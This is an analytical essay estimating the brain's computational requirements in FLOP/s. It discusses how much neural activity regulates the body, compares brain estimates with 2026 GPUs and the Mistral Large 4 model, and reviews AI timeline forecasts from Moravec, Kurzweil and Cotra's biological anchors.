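The other source of confusion is that the brain uses nearly as much energy when a person lies still as when they work on a hard problem. It makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. The neurologist Marcus Raichle, who drew attention to brain activity at rest, wrote in 2010 that tasks raise the brain's energy use by less than 5 per cent. Sharna Jamadar and colleagues (2025), in a review of how much energy cognition uses, likewise treat the extra energy needed for mental effort as small compared with what the brain uses anyway.

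*The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little* cites an estimate that a demanding task uses at most 0.2 extra calories. If these are food calories, a brain running on 20 watts uses that much in about 40 seconds. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* disputes that the extra energy use is negligible, citing animal experiments in which tasks used up glucose in particular brain regions and scans that show local rises in people. Both can be right, because a task that raises energy use by 10 per cent in a region with a tenth of the brain's consumption raises the total by only 1 per cent.

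Raichle's comparison measures how much the brain's energy consumption changes when a task begins, so it doesn't show that the other 95 per cent or more runs the body. Any activity that the task shares with rest cancels out. Someone resting in a scanner can still see, hear, remember yesterday's conversation, plan dinner and worry about the noise. All of this is cognition, and some of it uses the same circuits as the task. The default mode network also becomes less active during many tasks, which hides part of the increase elsewhere.

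Patients in a vegetative state offer a more direct test, because they breathe, digest food, sleep and wake, but show no sign of awareness. Steven Laureys and colleagues found that these patients' brains typically use only 40 to 50 per cent as much glucose as healthy ones. At least half of normal consumption is therefore unnecessary for keeping a body alive. This holds even though injury has destroyed brain tissue in many of these patients, since their bodies keep working without it. The glucose they still use also fuels the brain's upkeep and resting voltages, so regulating the body probably takes much less than half of normal consumption.

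### Whether large bodies need large brains

Bigger vertebrates tend to have bigger brains, and *Why big brains?* notes that the relationship is close. One explanation is that a bigger body takes more controlling. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* quotes Osvaldo Cairó: "For a larger organism, more brain capacity is needed to perform basic survival tasks." His examples are temperature control, breathing and motor skills. On this view, an elephant uses most of its brain to run its body. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls this the somatic factor hypothesis and infers from it that if two species have brains of the same size, the one with the smaller body should be cleverer.

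The encephalisation quotient (EQ), which Harry Jerison introduced, compares an animal's brain with the brain of a typical mammal of the same weight. With the brain's weight E and the body's weight P in grams,

EQ = E / (0.12 × P²ᐟ³).

The exponent of two-thirds matches how an animal's surface area grows with its weight. For an animal as heavy as a 65-kilogram person, the typical brain would weigh 0.12 × 65,000²ᐟ³ ≈ 194 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, so our EQ is 7, the same figure as in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*.

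This formula gives a rough upper limit on how much brain a body our size needs. If the typical mammal used its entire brain to run its body, people would need 194 grams, or 14 per cent of the brain, to run theirs. The true share must be lower, because other mammals also use their brains to see, learn and remember.

EQ does not predict intelligence well, though. Deaner and colleagues (2007) compared various brain measures with an overall measure of cognitive ability in non-human primates, based on many earlier experiments. Absolute brain size was the best predictor. EQ and other measures that correct for body size did worse, although correcting should have helped if large bodies used up a large share of the brain. Measures based on the neocortex did no better than whole-brain size. This is only weak evidence against the view that only the cortex matters, because neocortex size and whole-brain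 size are so closely correlated in primates that the comparison can hardly separate them. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* reports that absolute brain size and the ratio of neocortex to the rest of the brain both predict cognition better than relative brain size does.

The encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body size, can be a poor guide to cognitive ability. A capuchin monkey with roughly 70 grams of brain and 3 kilograms of body has an EQ of about 2.8. A gorilla with roughly 480 grams of brain and 120 kilograms of body has an EQ of only about 1.6, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

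This result counts against dividing by the brain size expected for the body, but less clearly against subtracting it. The somatic factor hypothesis concerns the brain mass left over after subtracting what the body needs. By Jerison's formula, the capuchin has 70 − 25 = 45 grams left and the gorilla has 480 − 292 = 188, which puts them in the right order. Subtraction works less well for elephants, because a 4.6-kilogram brain in a 5-tonne body leaves about 1,100 grams, nearly the same as the 1,156 grams left for a human. Deaner's finding therefore shows that the usual correction for body size makes predictions worse, but it does not prove that bodies need no brain.

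There is better evidence that regulating a larger body takes hardly any more brain activity. An elephant weighs more than 70 times as much as a person, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 0.7 billion neurons outside its cortex and cerebellum, the same as in people. A large animal still has only one heart and one body temperature to regulate. Children's brains are also close to adult size by the age of six, when most of their bodies' growth is still to come. *Why big brains?* also cites evidence that brain growth in carnivores has lagged behind body growth over evolutionary time, so a species can apparently grow larger for a while without a matching increase in brain size.

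A larger body has more skin to feel with and more muscle to move, which adds sensory and motor work for the brain. Whether an AI needs to do this work depends on its job. Carlsmith suggests that neurosurgery and calligraphy may rely heavily on the cerebellum. A robot surgeon would need much of the sensory and motor processing that a machine could do without if it only read and wrote.

### Barrett's body budget

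Barrett argues in *Seven and a Half Lessons About the Brain* (2020) that the brain's most important job is to manage the body's resources, which she compares to keeping a budget of water, salt and glucose. The technical term is allostasis, which means anticipating the body's needs and preparing to meet them. In one of her examples, a glass of water relieves thirst within seconds, though the water takes many minutes to reach the bloodstream. Relief comes early because the brain has learned to predict the effect of drinking and acts on that prediction.

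To predict needs, the brain also has to sense the state of the body, which is called interoception. Barrett and her colleagues think that the cortex does much of this sensing, and in a 2017 study (Kleckner et al.) they looked for the system responsible in people. They began with regions that tracing studies in monkeys had linked to the control of internal organs, then examined which parts of the human brain became more and less active together at rest. The study covered almost 700 people, according to *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system*, a follow-up with a more powerful scanner. The 2017 study found that the system consists of two known networks, the default mode network and the salience network, which responds to events that matter to a person. The two overlap in several of the regions that control internal organs, and many of these are also among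 the brain's most highly connected hubs.

*Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain* adds that, at rest, activity in the two networks rises and falls with heart activity, and that tasks designed to test control of the heart and blood vessels activate the networks. The networks are also linked to the brainstem, cerebellum and hippocampus.

If Barrett is right, we cannot count all of the cortex's activity as thinking. On her account, even the network that is active in remembering and daydreaming helps to regulate the body. But this evidence does not show how much of the cortex's activity goes to regulation. Brains may have evolved to regulate the body and still devote only a small share of their activity to it.

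The scans cannot settle the question either. With 16.3 billion neurons in about 475,000 cubic millimetres of cortex, a cube 3 millimetres wide, a common unit in brain scans, holds

27 × 34,000 ≈ 900,000 neurons.

Two functions can occupy the same cube of scanned brain tissue without sharing any neurons. Heartbeat and breathing also change blood flow and oxygen content, which the scanner measures, so some of the link with the heart may not reflect neural activity. Researchers can only partly correct for this.

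Evidence from brain damage suggests that the cortex is not essential for regulating the body. Philippi and colleagues (2012) described a man, known as Roger, who had lost most of his insula, anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex on both sides to an infection. These regions are central to Barrett's system. Roger had severe amnesia, because the infection had also damaged his memory system, but his intelligence was normal and his body kept working.

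### Damasio's patients

Damasio argues that good decisions depend on signals about the body, which is a stronger claim than Barrett's anatomy implies. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, in an operation for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could not organise a working day, lost his job and his savings, and seemed to feel very little about it. Another patient with similar damage spent nearly half an hour weighing two possible dates for his next appointment.

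Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that experience links options to bodily feelings. When a person considers an option that turned out badly before, the body reacts, or the brain imitates the reaction, and the option feels wrong before the person starts reasoning. Without these markers, a person has to work through every possibility.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) tested decision-making with a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose 100 cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay $100 per card but also carry fines of $1,250 for every ten cards, and the other two pay $50 with fines of $250. Ten cards therefore yield

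10 × 100 − 1,250 = −$250

from a bad deck and

10 × 50 − 250 = +$250

from a good one. Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients went on choosing the bad ones. In a further experiment in 1997, healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, and they did so before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients never did.

Later work has supported the finding that such damage impairs choices, but cast doubt on the explanation. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to choose well, so they did not need a bodily hunch. Fellows and Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks start with a run of wins, which players must learn to disregard. When they changed the order so that losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did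 as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have had trouble changing their minds. Steingroever and colleagues (2013) found that many healthy players prefer decks with rare losses, including one that loses money overall, so the game is a poor test of judgement.

North and O'Carroll (2001) found that people with spinal cord injuries, who receive much less feedback from the body, played normally. Heims and colleagues (2004) found the same in people whose autonomic nerves, which produce sweating and changes in heart rate, had failed. Damasio can answer that some signals still reach the brain through other nerves, or that the brain imitates the missing ones. The second answer makes his theory hard to test and implies that a decision-maker needs only a substitute for the body.

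*Interplay Between Cortical and Neurocardiac Interoceptive Processes* describes a role for interoception in memory and social interaction as well as decisions. It is easier to show that interoception plays a role in these abilities than to show that they require it. Elliot's case is still important for general AI because it shows that someone can reason well on tests and fail at ordinary life. He seems to have lost the ability to give options the right weight.

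### What a machine without a body would need

A machine could have goals and priorities without controlling a heart rate. It would still have to judge which outcomes are better, which problems deserve attention and when to stop deliberating. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) proposed giving robots soft, vulnerable bodies to look after, so that their choices would matter to them. This could give a machine priorities, but engineers can also supply them directly.

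Judging value can take very little extra arithmetic. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, uses one network both to suggest moves and to estimate who is winning. In its 20-block version, the shared layers perform about 8 × 10⁹ multiplications for each position. The layers that turn their output into an estimate of who is winning need about 185,000 more:

185,000 / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.002 per cent.

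People's priorities must be harder to compute than Go's single, fixed goal, because people have many goals that conflict. Most of the computation in the example also goes into understanding the position, which the shared layers do. But that computation is thinking, which an estimate for the cortex already includes.

Even a machine that did have a body to regulate might need little computation for it. As an illustration, tracking 1,000 internal quantities, such as temperatures and fluid levels, at 1,000 FLOP each ten times a second would take 10⁷ FLOP/s, a hundred-millionth of 10¹⁵. Predicting the body's needs takes more than tracking them, because a person has to know that a hill is coming before the heart can prepare for it. The part that takes the most computation is again knowledge of the world, which an intelligent machine needs anyway.

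### The largest deduction

The structures beneath the cortex allow a deduction of at most 8 per cent. Any further deduction has to come from the cortex, where nobody has measured how much activity regulates the body. Suppose that the default mode and salience networks occupy a third of the cortex and spend half their activity on regulation that a machine could omit. The second assumption is deliberately generous, given how much remembering and planning the default mode network does. With 82 per cent of the brain's mass in the cortex and its white matter, the whole deduction is

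0.08 + 0.82 × ⅓ × ½ ≈ 0.22,

which lowers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 7.8 × 10¹⁴. Byrnes's factor of two would lower it to 5 × 10¹⁴, but only by leaving out smell and other abilities as well.

An estimate for the cortex alone already excludes the hypothalamus and brainstem, so subtracting them again would be a mistake. The only remaining deduction is for the cortical activity that regulates the body, which is at most a sixth of the cortex's total on these assumptions. Deducting a full sixth would reduce a cortical estimate of 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to about 4.2 × 10¹⁴.

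## Brain estimates compared with the computers and models of 2026

A single AI chip made in 2026 performs more arithmetic per second than Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain, and about 35 times the 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that his estimate suggests for the cortex. Whether it could do a brain's work also depends on its memory and on software that may not exist yet.

### What current chips can do

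According to NVIDIA's specification, its Rubin GPU performs 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers, both for dense arithmetic. The chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 19.2 terabytes per second. The table shows how many brains one chip would match if only arithmetic counted.

| Estimate for the whole brain | Brains matched at 8 bits | Brains matched at 16 bits |
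|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1,750 | 400 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 17.5 | 4 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit operations would be adequate. If so, six chips are enough for the top of his range, and NVIDIA sells them in racks of 72. Only the much higher estimates exceed the capacity of a single rack. Running a deep network for every neuron would take 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 57,000 chips, more than the 40,000 that NVIDIA expects a 100-megawatt data centre to hold.

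The same data centre would match far fewer brains in memory than in arithmetic. Its 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s would match 700,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. At one byte per synapse, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses needs 100 terabytes, so the data centre's 12 petabytes of GPU memory would hold only about 120 brains.

The K computer could perform 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2013, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, but no program of that time could do the full range of human intellectual work. If his central estimate is right, machines have had brain-level computing power for more than a decade, and the price of that power and the programs that use it have changed since then.

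### The arithmetic in one language model

Few developers of leading AI systems publish the size of their models, but the French company Mistral does. It released the 1 trillion parameters of its language model Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model produces text one token at a time, and each token is a word or a piece of one.

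Mistral (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave 49 billion for an earlier preview. Most of the parameters belong to groups called experts, and for each token the model selects a few experts and leaves the rest idle. An active parameter takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so each token costs

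2 × 52 × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP.

At 50 tokens per second, an illustrative speed, the model needs

10¹¹ × 50 ≈ 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

That is about 190 times less than 10¹⁵ and half of 10¹³, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

The sum leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Suppose a model has 60 layers and represents each token by 8,000 numbers in each layer. Comparing a new token with one earlier token takes two operations per number, and mixing in the earlier token's content takes two more:

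4 × 60 × 8,000 ≈ 1.9 million FLOP per earlier token.

With 1,000 earlier tokens, this adds only 2 per cent to the computation. But Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens, and at that length attention would take 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP for each new token, nearly 20 times as much as everything else. At 50 tokens per second, the total would reach about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. These dimensions are made up, and many models use shortcuts that reduce the computation needed for attention, so this is closer to an upper figure than a typical one.

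People also run several copies of a model on one problem and keep the best answer. A hundred copies, none of them processing long texts, would use 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is about the estimate for the cortex.

Long reasoning increases the total arithmetic a model does for a task, but not its speed. In a comparison published by Mistral, AI coding programs used millions of tokens per task on average. Five million tokens at 10¹¹ FLOP each come to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much arithmetic in a little over eight minutes, and almost 30 times as much in four hours of programming. This estimate is rough, because coding programs often reuse saved results when they reread text, which reduces the arithmetic, while attention to long texts adds to it.

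### Parameters and synapses

Mistral Large 4 has about 100 times fewer parameters than the low estimate of synapses in the whole brain (10¹⁴), and about 1,000 times fewer than the high estimate (10¹⁵). People often treat this gap as a measure of how far AI has to go, reasoning that parameters and synaptic weights both store what a network has learned.

However, a model can use one parameter in many places. A convolutional network, a common type for processing images, stores a small edge detector once and applies it across the whole picture. A language model likewise applies the same parameters to every word of a text. Steven Byrnes points out that the primary visual cortex can't reuse parameters this way. It has perhaps hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a small part of the view, and each patch presumably has to learn about edges separately.

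The two also work at different rates. At 50 tokens per second, Mistral Large 4 uses its active parameters

52 × 10⁹ × 50 = 2.6 × 10¹² times per second,

compared with about 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses in the middle of Carlsmith's range. By that measure the model is about 40 times smaller than a brain, instead of 100 to 1,000 times.

Unlike a parameter, a synapse has an effect that rises and fades over milliseconds, and it keeps changing as a person learns. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and the model retains what it picks up from a conversation only while the text is still in its context. If human intelligence depends on constant learning, some of the brain's extra synapses may serve that purpose. So we can't infer from the synapse count how many parameters a general AI would need.

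### Byrnes's case for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Byrnes thinks even Carlsmith's central estimate is too high. He considered an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, running a few years after people had learned how to build one. He concluded that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s was "a very conservative upper bound" on what it would need. The argument has three steps:

1. About 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second. Byrnes drops the top of Carlsmith's range because he thinks 10¹⁵ synapses is too many.
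2. One FLOP per arrival is enough. Byrnes finds it plausible that dendrites mostly perform simple logic, such as checking whether several neighbouring inputs have arrived together, which could take less than one FLOP per input.
3. A program that used the brain's methods directly would need far less arithmetic than one that imitated neurons, perhaps 100 times less. Byrnes says that he gives no justification for this number.

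The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, illustrates what he means by the last step. It ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, programs that imitated it well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz PCs. A programmer who later tried to copy the console perfectly struggled to make his program run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine, a thousand times faster than the original.

The count of arrivals is well supported. The neocortex has 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which at Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second gives 2.4 × 10¹³ arrivals per second. The first two steps already lead to 10¹⁴ or less without the unexplained factor of 100, which Byrnes needs mainly as a safety margin in case one FLOP per arrival is too few.

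It may well be too few if the AI has to keep learning. A researcher who goes by the name davidad put the cost at about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, counting idle synapses as well. He pictured each compartment of a neuron as a system of about ten interacting variables that changes roughly 100 times a second. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that gives

10¹⁴ × 1,000 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Davidad said his estimate would be a lot lower without learning and memory. Byrnes wants his AI to learn continually, so the objection applies to it. In response to the general worry about learning, he argues that the brain needs to update itself only when something surprises it, and that the vast majority of spike arrivals have nothing to do with learning. Neither of them has measurements that would settle the matter.

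Forecasters on the website Metaculus also gave a much higher figure than Byrnes did. When he wrote, the median of their 108 forecasts was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated. He suspected they were imagining a much larger version of existing AI, with no important new ideas. The gap between his figure and theirs may therefore come more from different assumptions about future software than about the brain.

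### How much a brain has to store

The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so by Byrnes's estimate a single card could do enough arithmetic for a human-level AI. But the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so he also had to argue that the brain holds surprisingly little information.

He started from GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. He guessed that it would fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it knows about 100 times as much as any one person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's share of such knowledge would then take up about one gigabyte, or roughly 10¹⁰ bits. He assigned it to about a tenth of the cortex, which makes 10¹¹ bits for the whole cortex, or around 10 gigabytes. Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, that is

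10¹¹ / 10¹⁴ = 0.001 bits per synapse.

Bartol and his colleagues found at least 4.7 bits per synapse, nearly 5,000 times Byrnes's figure. Both figures can be right, because Bartol's group estimated how many strengths a synapse can have, while Byrnes estimated how much useful knowledge a person keeps. Many synapses may hold copies of the same information. Byrnes suggests, for example, that one working connection might consist of ten neighbouring synapses, repeated in several groups of neurons.

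The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the comparison with GPT-3. A commenter under his post objected that it assumes GPT-3 has the capacity needed for human-level language, and that this is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes has some support from outside language, since fairly small models can recognise speech and control robots. He later considered 100 gigabytes instead of 10 and decided it made little difference. One hundred gigabytes would not fit on the gaming card without further compression, but it would fit on one Rubin GPU, which could read through all of it about 190 times a second.

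### Sparse wiring and slow memory

The main technical objection to Byrnes's figure is that the brain's wiring is sparse, so a dense calculation on a graphics card would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The commenter who worked this out also argued that memory bandwidth is a tighter limit than arithmetic. Running a network for a single brain takes about one byte of memory traffic per operation, so 10¹⁴ operations per second need 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² bytes per second, so the commenter concluded that the job would take 100 cards.

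Language models have the same problem. To write for one user at 8 bits per parameter, a chip reads a byte of memory for each active parameter and performs two operations with it. A Rubin GPU can perform about 900 operations in the time it takes to read one byte:

(1.75 × 10¹⁶) / (1.92 × 10¹³) ≈ 910.

With a single user, its arithmetic units would therefore be busy about 0.2 per cent of the time. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical commentary on NVIDIA's newest racks, lists generating text with a lot of saved context among the jobs that gain most from faster memory. Companies keep the units busier partly by serving many users at once, so that a chip uses each parameter it reads in many calculations. Many copies of one artificial brain could share their weights in the same way, as long as they didn't each learn different things.

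The commenter's two figures describe different programs, though. The dense calculation reads 10¹⁷ weights per second, most of them for connections that don't exist. At one byte each, that would take about 5,200 Rubin GPUs. The figure of 100 gaming cards assumes that the program reads a weight only when a spike arrives. Six Rubin GPUs would be fast enough for that. But a GPU fetches memory in blocks of 32 bytes or more, so if the weights are scattered, most of each block could go unused, which would raise the number of GPUs to about 170.

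But storing 10¹⁴ weights at one byte each would take about 350 Rubin GPUs, which together could read the weights fast enough even with the waste. So a program that copies the brain's synapses is limited more by storage than by arithmetic or reading speed.

A computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models reached a similar conclusion in a comment on the same post. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that every connection is updated 1,000 times a second, which takes 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Seventeen GPUs of the time could do the arithmetic, but he thought it might take 960 to hold the 68 terabytes of weights, at about $24 million. With current GPUs, it would take four to do the arithmetic and 237 to hold the weights.

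Byrnes replied that a program doesn't have to store each of the brain's synapses. The brain may represent an idea by a scattered set of active neurons, but a program could give the idea a serial number and look it up in a table. He also argued that people use only a small part of what they know at any moment. A friend's remark can remind you of a drawing from school that you had not thought of for years, which would make no sense if your brain searched all its memories with every thought.

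The commenter who favoured 10¹⁷ FLOP/s replied that storing information compactly can require more computation each time it is used. For example, some programs store a three-dimensional scene in a small neural network and have to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point, while a larger table would give the colour almost at once. The brain may therefore have so many synapses because they reduce the computation it needs. On this view, a language model is small but uses computation inefficiently, since it uses every parameter all the time.

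That description no longer fits Mistral Large 4, which uses about 5 per cent of its parameters for each token. This brings it somewhat closer to the brain, which has a large store of knowledge but little activity at any moment. The model activates its parameters in large blocks that suit a GPU, so it can combine sparse activity with fast dense arithmetic. The objection is strong against a program that copies the brain's wiring, but much weaker against one designed for the hardware from the start, which is the kind Byrnes had in mind.

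### What the performance of current models suggests

Whether a program of that kind could do everything a brain does is partly an empirical question. Mistral Large 4 is a useful case because it does skilled work and the amount of arithmetic it uses is known. FrontierCode 2.0, a private test by the company Cognition, assesses whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change written by an AI program. Mistral reports that the model scored 19.7 per cent, the best of the openly released models in the comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 41 per cent.

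More capable models exist. In a blind comparison that Mistral also reports, graders preferred code written by Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, on 78 per cent of prompts. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for Opus.

These results could mean that the brain estimates are too high. Mistral Large 4 does some of the programming work that Carlsmith used as an example, at 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or perhaps 10¹⁴ with very long texts. If the brain uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the same work, either engineers have found a method that needs less computation, or most of the brain's operations contribute little to that work.

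But a language model does only part of what a brain does, so it should be compared with only part of a brain. Byrnes guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in language models. A tenth of 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is 5 × 10¹³, ten times what the model uses with short texts. At the low end of the synapse-based range for the neocortex, a tenth is only 1.5 × 10¹², less than the model uses. The apparent 190-fold saving could therefore be only tenfold, or there could be no saving.

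The models may instead use less arithmetic because they do less. Mistral Large 4 fell short on about four-fifths of FrontierCode, and neither coding test covers learning a job over several months, noticing a colleague's mood or fixing a tap. Byrnes thinks people still outperform AI mainly at working out how to do things they don't already know how to do. When he first wrote about this, he was comparing people with GPT-3, and AI has improved a great deal since. It is hard to tell whether the coding scores show a weakness, because Mistral gives none for human programmers, who might fail many of the same tasks if they had never seen the software.

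Even a real weakness wouldn't show that the model does too little computation, because it might have been trained badly or on the wrong data. Mistral's results offer a small test of this. Three more weeks of training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench from 28 to 41 per cent, while it wrote 30 per cent fewer tokens. The preview version must have had enough computation for many of the tasks it failed, since the improved model completed more of them with less. The two scores may not be perfectly comparable, because Mistral measured the first itself and took the second from an outside index. On a wider index of coding tests, the model also roughly matched GLM-5.3, another open model, with 47 per cent fewer tokens per task.

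More computation helps in some cases. Mistral offers three levels of reasoning and recommends the highest, which lets the model reason at greater length, for the hardest problems. A weakness that disappears when the same model reasons for longer was caused at least partly by too little computation. If the weakness remains however long the model runs, the cause is probably what the model has learned or how it learns.

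For writing software, the first reading has better support. Systems that use well under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can do some of the work that people are paid for, and they have been failing less without using more arithmetic per token. This is some evidence that this part of the brain's work requires less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It is much weaker evidence about seeing, moving and learning from experience, which account for a large part of the brain's activity.

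## Training, and the forecasts built on brain estimates

A computer powerful enough to run a human mind would still need the right software. If engineers could copy a newborn's brain onto it, the copy would need years of experience before it could do any useful work. If they can't copy a brain, they have to find suitable weights by training, which can take far more computation than running the finished system. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is therefore not enough to predict when general AI will arrive. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected the software to arrive along with affordable hardware or within about a decade of it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the computation needed for training as well.

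### Dating AI by the price of hardware

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec describes how his forecasts changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s, AI researchers' computers performed about a million operations per second. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought this was fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec compared switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits, and concluded that a machine would have to be a million times faster.

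| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | When Moravec expected a machine to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | By about 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, in a $1,000 personal computer |

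In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec was more hopeful than the late-1970s row suggests, and wrote of human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". The mid-1980s forecast appeared in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and some writers give the forecast date as 2010. The dates may differ because an expensive supercomputer would reach a given speed years before a $10,000 machine.

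The later forecasts did well at predicting hardware. In 1996 ASCI Red, a supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory, passed 10¹² FLOP/s, about when Moravec had expected. The RTX 4090 gaming card went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 money. It can perform at least 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on dense arithmetic, so it met his last target about eight years early. But neither machine came with a program that could think like a person.

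Kurzweil's hardware forecast was less accurate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a personal computer to reach his brain figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, was still at least 20 times too slow. He allowed more time for software, and his later books predicted human-level AI in 2029, a date that has not yet passed. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also started from the brain's processing power and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

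Moravec focused on cheap machines because, as he proposed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and a supercomputer used for weapons physics does nothing for robotics. The economist Robin Hanson asked him whether it would then be better to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire all the rest. In the same exchange (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 1998), Moravec wrote that human intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed. He expected robots to acquire that knowledge in stages, much as animals' brains had evolved, but his forecast dates include no estimate of how much computation this would take.

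### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tries to supply such an estimate. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained that she used the date when training such a system becomes affordable as a stand-in for when it arrives. She saw reasons why the real date could be earlier or later.

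In the version she gave most weight, the brain sets the size of the model. Simplified a little, the calculation is

training FLOP = F × H × E.

F is the number of FLOP the model uses to do as much thinking as a person does in one second. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model has done well. E is the number of stretches of experience of that length the model needs, which grows with its number of parameters.

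Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten, because she expected the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than evolution's. Judging from existing networks, a model with an F of 10¹⁶ would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Suppose that it needs one experience per parameter. If each lasts a second, as when a model predicts the next word, training takes

10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

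If the model has to practise skills whose results take a year to appear, it takes

10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra's own rule for how data needs grow is more careful but gives nearly the same range. Her biggest source of uncertainty was the horizon length, which alone changes the answer by seven orders of magnitude.

She also considered other ways to read a training cost off biology. One starts from the genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. A model with that many parameters, learning from one five-year experience for each, would need about 10³³ FLOP. Another adds up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a tiny worm, at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes

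10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| What sets the training cost | Median FLOP, with the methods of 2020 | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, times 1,000 | about 10²⁷ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network and its data | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ | 65% |
| The size of the genome | about 10³³ | 10% |
| All of animal evolution | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | more than evolution | 10% |

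To turn these estimates into dates, Cotra forecast how quickly chips would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the FLOP required. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

### The lifetime calculation

A person takes about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s throughout, the total is

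10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

That was within reach even in 2020. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP in 2019 and cost around $1 million. Cotra thought if ten times as much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have paid for it. This was one reason she gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5 per cent.

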